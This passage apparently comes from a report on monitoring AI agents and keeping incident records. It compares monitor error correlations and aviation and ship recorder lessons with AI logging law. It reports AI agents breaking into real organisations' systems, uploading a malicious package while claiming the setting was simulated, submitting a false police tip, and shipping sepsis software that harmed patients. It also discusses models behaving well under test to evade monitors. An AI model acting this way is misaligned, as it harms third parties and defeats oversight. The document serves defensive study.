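Using a different model helps more, but the size of the benefit varies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured errors in judging labels for online products. The table shows their results alongside those of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues.

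| Study | What counts as similar | Correlation, similar models | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | The same model, run twice | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | Same family | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same provider, leading models only | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Adding a second copy of the same model as a monitor provides little redundancy. A model from another family is better, but none of these studies found monitors that were close to independent, and among the leading models, using one from a different company made no difference.

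The main objection to choosing a second monitor because it differs from the first is that it may be worse. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of bad events, and the owner adds a weak one that misses half of them but whose misses are independent of the first's. Together they miss 5%, hardly better than the 5.5% from adding a strong monitor that also misses 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. If the weak monitor's misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the first's, the pair misses 8%.

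*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) reports much the same result from tests of 24 openly available models that looked for deliberate flaws in code. Pairing a monitor with one from a different model family worked no better than pairing it with an equally skilled one from the same family. Weak monitors often disagreed with the others because they made different mistakes. When Jha chose monitors on one set of data and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best panel of three scored 0.723.

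Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a test using 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by a leading model from another company raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may come from that model's skill rather than from using two different models. A cheap model from a different company gave no advantage.

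A second monitor may still help despite these results, because most of the studies combined models by averaging or majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If either of two monitors can raise an alert, the pair can catch problems that averaging or voting would miss, provided that reviewers can handle the false alarms.

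### Different evidence, simple rules and people

Changing what the second monitor examines is probably more useful than changing who made it. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions with monitors that also saw its written reasoning. The reasoning revealed some cases that left no evidence in the actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors limited to actions detected much less, though in small models. But written reasoning can be missing or misleading. A network log is a good complement because it records an agent's contact with an outside server whether or not the reasoning mentions it, although ordinary activity such as downloading software causes false alarms. These studies compared detection rates but did not measure how often two monitors miss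 the same case, so the size of the benefit is still unknown.

A model's internal activity is another source of evidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research in which small classifiers of this activity screened cases for a more expensive language model. The combination performed nearly as well as the language model alone, at little more than the classifiers' cost. Like OpenAI's layers, this arrangement saves money but adds no redundancy for detection. To act as a second monitor, the classifiers would have to raise alerts themselves.

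A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a job contacts an address outside an approved list. A person can test such a rule almost completely, and the agent's explanations can't change its result. It would have flagged the outside contacts that some of OpenAI's assessments missed. Still, the case for rules rests more on engineering judgment than on measurements. The rule raises few false alarms if the list is accurate and many if nobody maintains it. An owner should judge it on the one boundary it covers, where it may miss almost nothing, even though it is a very weak monitor across all kinds of misbehaviour and the objection about weak monitors seems to apply.

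People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kohli estimated that a panel of people contained roughly twice as many independent votes as the panel of models, though this treats the people as interchangeable.

Human review can reveal a shared blind spot only if it includes sessions that no monitor flagged. The system Tarre describes sent suspicious cases to people, which helps find false alarms but not misses. OpenAI's later random sample of unflagged activity goes to another model, which may have the same blind spot, so a person would need to review at least part of that sample.

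Random review adds no false alarms of the usual kind, but reading 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Even if none of them is bad, a system with a million sessions a day could still miss up to about 1,000 events daily. Reviewers may also fail to understand a long technical session, so they need the same planted tests as the people who review alerts. Random review can therefore help measure the other monitors, but it is unlikely to catch any particular event.

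### When AI agents leave the checking to each other

Two agents that could each catch a problem alone may both let it pass when they work together. Sagan described this among human guards, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in AI agents.

In one experiment, Claude models were asked to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

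The teams' software usually caught fewer cases. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But on a second task, a program for recommending news, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, 3 points. An owner therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that the teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it once they had noticed. Across all the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Statistically adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

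Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's files, increased the catch rate by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, and the two together were the most reliable remedy.

The experiment covered only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had ended. On the news task, the three behaviours explained much less of the difference. The agents were writing software, not monitoring anything, so applying the result to monitors takes some guesswork. Still, it seems sensible to take the same precautions with AI monitors as with human checkers, by having them reach conclusions separately and making one named person responsible.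 A safety lead for the monitors would need the authority to pause a job. The owner would also have to test the lead, which would become a new single point of failure.

### Why a past miss rate may not last

Old failure records are useful for pumps because a pump installed this year is usually much like last year's, but an AI model can change several times a year. A joint miss rate applies to two particular monitors, the model they examine and one set of events, and changing any of these can alter it. Jha found an apparent advantage in mixing model families, but it was no longer statistically significant after two more monitors were added to the original 22. Kim and Goel's findings suggest that upgrading both monitors will tend to make their mistakes more alike, so a correlation measured before the upgrade may well be too low.

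*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls a monitor's detection rate a lagging indicator and warns that a model may evade its monitor even if its written reasoning scores well on every measure of quality.

A worse difficulty is that a model, unlike a pump, might behave well when it detects a test and otherwise misbehave in ways its monitors tend to miss. Suppose half of its bad actions are of kinds that both monitors always miss, and the rest resemble the test set. Both monitors then miss about 53% of bad actions (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.055), although their joint miss rate on the test set is still 5.5%. Training that rewards unflagged behaviour can have the same effect even if the model doesn't plan to deceive anyone, which is one reason OpenAI keeps alerts out of its training rewards.

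More test events of the same kind would narrow the interval around 5.5% but would not move the estimate closer to 53%. The owner should write new events after every significant change to the model or either monitor, and keep some of them out of all training data. The measured rate is useful for choosing between two pairs of monitors, but it is weak support for removing a limit that doesn't depend on detection, such as a block on internet access.

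## Keeping records that investigators can use

If every monitor misses an event, people can still discover it later from records. They also need records to work out why an event happened, whether or not a monitor raised an alert.

To be useful to investigators, a record must continue throughout the incident and survive it. Its times must match those of other records, and nobody should be able to alter it unnoticed. It needs enough context for a stranger to interpret it, and somebody has to read it. For decades, aircraft and ships have carried recorders made for investigators, but in two accidents in 2024 the recorders lost data because they lost power.

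### Jeju Air flight 2216

On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed with its wheels up at Muan, South Korea, and hit an embankment beyond the runway. The crash killed 179 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder had both stopped recording about four minutes before the crash, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*.

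The control tower warned the crew about birds at 08:57:50, both recordings stopped at 08:58:50, and the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57, according to Good Morning America's report on the preliminary investigation report. The missing 4 minutes and 7 seconds include the landing and probably most of what the pilots said about the emergency.

The aircraft's automatic position broadcasts ended at the same moment as the recordings. For that reason, the leading theory two weeks after the accident was a total loss of electrical power, according to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*. If so, this was a common-cause failure of two recorders in separate boxes.

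A US rule, 14 CFR 25.1457, addresses this problem for voice recorders on large aeroplanes. It requires an independent power source that runs the recorder and the cockpit's area microphone for 10 minutes, plus or minus one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Even the nine-minute minimum would have covered the sound missing from the Jeju Air flight. The upper limit matters too, because a recorder that runs too long after an accident may overwrite what investigators need.

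The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the requirement in 2008, but only for newly built aircraft. The compliance date was April 7, 2010, and AEA's *FAA Extends the Compliance Date for Cockpit Voice Recorder* (2010) describes a later extension for certain aircraft. The Jeju Air plane dated from 2009, before that date. The NTSB, Boeing and the main US pilots' union had wanted existing aircraft to get the backup supply too. The FAA refused in *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) because fitting it could require major alterations at considerable cost. Airliners often fly for 25 years or more, so a rule for new aircraft takes decades to reach the whole fleet.

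South Korea had a similar gap. Its standard covered only aircraft that first received an airworthiness certificate after January 2018, and in 2025 the transport ministry planned to extend it to all aircraft that airlines newly bring into service, according to The Asia Business Daily. Neither country's requirement covers the flight data recorder. According to the newspaper, this is because an aircraft without power generates no flight data. That is only partly true, because some airliner instruments run on a battery when the generators fail.

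An airliner's two recorders also provide less redundancy than they seem to, because they store different information. The 2008 rule requires that no single electrical failure outside the recorders disable both. One reason was the 1998 crash of Swissair flight 111, whose crew had cut power to both recorders while looking for the source of smoke. Separate power supplies make it more likely that one recorder keeps running, but investigators still lose what the other would have recorded. The NTSB had recommended two combined recorders, one near each end of the aircraft, each storing both sound and flight data. The FAA did not require them because of the cost.

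### The Dali

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and killed six members of a road crew.

The voyage data recorder on the containership Dali had a battery for its bridge microphones but none for the unit that stored data such as position, speed and heading. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the first blackout began at 1:25 a.m., and for 58 seconds the recorder stored only sound. When power failed again at 1:27:04, the emergency generator was already running, so the recorder stored both sound and data.

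Several of the ship's navigation systems had their own UPS and kept producing data during the first blackout, but the recorder that should have saved the data was off. The recorder still complied with International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules, which require two hours of reserve power for recording bridge sound but not for other data.

The sound was also hard to use. The recorder combined six of the seven bridge microphones in pairs, so investigators could not filter out an alarm without affecting the voices on the same channel. It captured only the bridge's side of telephone calls, not what the engine room reported.

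The Dali's recording was also hard to extract. Investigators had to remove the memory and take it to the manufacturer's facility in Texas, where a full download took 36 hours. Six hours of sound came out as 2,160 files, one per minute for each of six channels. Ships' recorders must already pass an annual test that checks whether the data can be recovered. The Dali's case suggests that the test should include exporting a full month of recordings in a format that ordinary software can play.

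A record also contains only what its designers chose to log. A loose signal wire had caused the first blackout. Engineers found it by checking connections one at a time, after two more blackouts during the investigation. When investigators later pulled the wire out as a test, the power failed at once, but the event logs of the switchboard's protection relays recorded no trip.

The NTSB has asked the US Coast Guard to propose that the IMO, among other changes, require recording of data from every required system that still has power in a blackout. This may take a long time, since the NTSB first recommended recorders for large ships in 1976 and the first international requirement took effect in 2002.

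### Keeping the record until somebody needs it

Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of audio. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio.

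The NTSB listed 14 such losses between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 at least 14 more had hampered its investigations. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) therefore raised the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. It applies to airliners built since May 16, 2025, and to smaller groups of aircraft from 2027 and 2029. A 2024 Act of Congress also requires existing airliners to have 25-hour recorders by May 2030.

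These changes help when people discover an incident late, but more memory would not have recovered the four minutes missing from the Jeju Air flight. Some new recorders include a backup battery, and airlines replacing old units should choose one, though the Act's 25-hour requirement doesn't mention backup power.

By the same reasoning, the minimum retention period for any log is the longest time an incident might go unnoticed plus the time somebody needs to preserve the record.

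### Matching the clocks

Investigators usually have to combine several records whose clocks differ. On an aircraft, the flight data recorder logs when a pilot presses the radio switch and the voice recorder captures the transmission, so investigators can align the two recordings by matching each press to its transmission.

Computers can measure the difference directly. Suppose a host sends a time request at 0.000 seconds by its own clock. A time server receives it at 2.050 and answers at 2.060 by the server's clock, and the answer arrives at 0.110 by the host's clock. The difference is:

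((2.050 − 0.000) + (2.060 − 0.110)) / 2 = 2.000 seconds

The host's clock is therefore 2 seconds slow. The calculation assumes that the request and the answer took equally long to travel. Together they took 0.1 seconds, so the result can be wrong by at most 0.05 seconds.

The host should log this error as well as correct it, because a clock that suddenly moves backwards can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Numbering the entries preserves their order within one host, but ordering events across hosts still depends on the clocks. If two hosts' clocks may each be wrong by half a second, investigators can't tell the order of events on different hosts that are less than a second apart, and an AI agent can take several actions in that time.

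Readings also have to be frequent enough to show how something moved. In the 2008 rulemaking, the FAA proposed recording some flight controls 16 times a second. Airbus, Boeing and three others accepted that once or twice a second was inadequate but thought 16 times was excessive, and Boeing suggested four. If a rudder swung from side to side once a second and the recorder sampled it once a second, it would appear motionless in the data, because every sample would catch it in the same position.

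### Protecting the record from alteration

The IMO standard requires ship recorders to resist tampering as far as practical and to record any attempt. This is harder for AI systems, because the agent under investigation may have had access to the machines that hold the log.

A common method is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. A change of one character in the data produces a completely different fingerprint. The logging program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

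fingerprint<sub>n</sub> = H(fingerprint<sub>n−1</sub>, entry<sub>n</sub>)

If somebody edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards. The program should therefore send its latest fingerprint every minute to a store that the intruder can't change. The intruder can then alter or delete only about the last minute of entries undetected.

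A chain of fingerprints reveals changes but can't restore the original, so the owner also needs a second copy. Different administrators should manage that copy, in storage that blocks edits and deletions until the retention period ends. Fingerprints also can't show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it, or whether the program left something out.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

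In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which models had got into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic, the earliest dated from April. The company began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The transcripts already existed, but Anthropic began this search only after another company's incident.

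Anthropic (2026) explains that its first search of the transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. A first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

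This is reassuring, but finding the four again was a fairly weak test. Like OpenAI's replay of its July incident, it covered very few cases, all of them already known. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

A transcript can also mislead its reader. In all four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to classify it as causing no real harm. An investigator therefore needs the actual network settings and traffic, recorded by something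 other than the model.

With enough recorded context, investigators can restart the model partway through the incident, change one piece of evidence and see what it does, which is impossible after an air crash. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its environment was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had suggested in July that its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After these and other tests, it concluded that their reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly.

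To repeat such a test, investigators need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the results its tools returned and the environment's settings. A developer that keeps the transcript but deletes that version of the model can no longer repeat the test.

### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

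An AI model sent a tip through a police website, but the site's spam filter caught it, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Once they knew the date, they found the tip in the website's records, which gave them a second copy that did not depend on Anthropic.

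Most of the 81-day delay passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so faster reporting alone would have shortened it by at most nine days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that the company ended the test process and added a validation step for future tests. By then it had also started using a classifier that blocks some escape attempts and unexpected internet access in real time, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. But this test was supposed to use the internet, so a check for unexpected access might well not have stopped the tip. A weekly list of every outside form that a model had submitted would probably have revealed it within days.

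### What AI law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

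Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic's fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August at the earliest.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup plans as one way to do this. A regulator could argue that logging is part of the system and must be resilient too. But these articles do not specify that a log must keep running in a power cut, be stored separately or pass a recovery test. A hospital could keep an AI system and its log on one disk. If that disk failed during an incident, investigators would have no log, and the hospital might have trouble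 showing it had met its retention duty.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 12 would not have covered Anthropic's evaluations or OpenAI's.

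ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI system logging, could supply some of the missing detail. National standards bodies received a draft in 2025, so buyers should check whether a final version is out before citing it in a contract. Following it would create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the European Commission listed it as a harmonised standard.

Two US states require incident reports instead of continuous logs. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours for reporting,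 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither deadline would have made much difference to the police tip. The tip injured nobody, so it would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. Even if it had, the 15 days would have started on September 28, and Anthropic told the police within nine days. A 72-hour limit would have saved six days.

A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers little reason to search their logs, because a company that doesn't look will find fewer incidents it has to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the California law and an EU code of practice, lists several ways the company might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, user complaints and the press. Regulators could ask when each incident happened and when it was discovered, which would show which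 companies were finding incidents late.

| | US airliners | Cargo ships | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Cockpit sound, plus flight data such as altitude and control positions | Bridge sound and radio, plus data such as position, speed and rudder angle | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with a detailed list only for remote biometric identification |
| Retention | 25 hours of flight data; 2 hours of sound, or 25 on new aircraft | 30 days on board, with the last 48 hours in protected capsules | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
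| Independent power | About 10 minutes for sound on aircraft built since about 2010; none for flight data | 2 hours for bridge sound; none for other data | Not specified |
| Separation | Two containers; no single outside electrical failure may disable both recorders | One fixed capsule, one that floats free and one long-term store | Not specified |
| Testing | The crew must be able to check the voice recorder before flight | Annual test, including whether data is recoverable | No test of the log specified |

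AI logs have the longest retention period in the table but no specified protection during an incident. Crash-proof capsules would make little sense in a data centre, but the last three rows of the table still apply there. A regulator could require a second copy of the logs in another location, a stated time that logging must continue without normal power, and a yearly test in which somebody outside the team retrieves the logs from a chosen hour.

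### Privacy and cost

Pilots' groups objected to longer voice recordings in 2008 and again before the 2026 rule. They feared that employers or prosecutors would misuse the recordings, and that pilots would talk less openly in the cockpit. The FAA replied that it is not allowed to use recordings to penalise pilots and that the value to investigators outweighs the privacy concern. It also acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording, so the pilots' worry about employers remains unanswered.

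For AI, the privacy argument depends on whose words the log contains. Internal test runs usually contain little personal information, so developers have no strong privacy reason to delete them quickly. Two years seems a reasonable minimum, since one incident took at least six months to find. Conversations with the public can include medical or financial details, so a developer could delete the text early and keep only the time, the model version, the tools used and the outside addresses contacted for longer. That would be enough to find many incidents, though often not enough to explain them. The system should log each time someone opens the full text, including who opened it and why.

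In aviation, planning for long retention from the start is much cheaper than adding it later. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, whereas replacing the recorder on an existing one costs about $25,000. Doing so across the US fleet of 23,273 aircraft would cost roughly $582 million for the equipment alone.

Storage is a smaller obstacle for AI developers. If each of 481 million transcripts takes up 200 kilobytes, together they occupy about 96 terabytes, which costs around $23,000 a year to store at $20 per terabyte per month. Having a model review 9.2 million of them at 10 cents each would cost $920,000. These prices are invented and long agent runs can be far larger, but reviewing the records will often cost more than storing them.

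If reviewing every record is too much work, it is better to search selectively than to delete records, because a later incident may show investigators what they should have been searching for. Regardless of the normal retention period, anyone who suspects an incident should be able to suspend deletion immediately. Pilots can already do this by switching off the voice recorder after landing.
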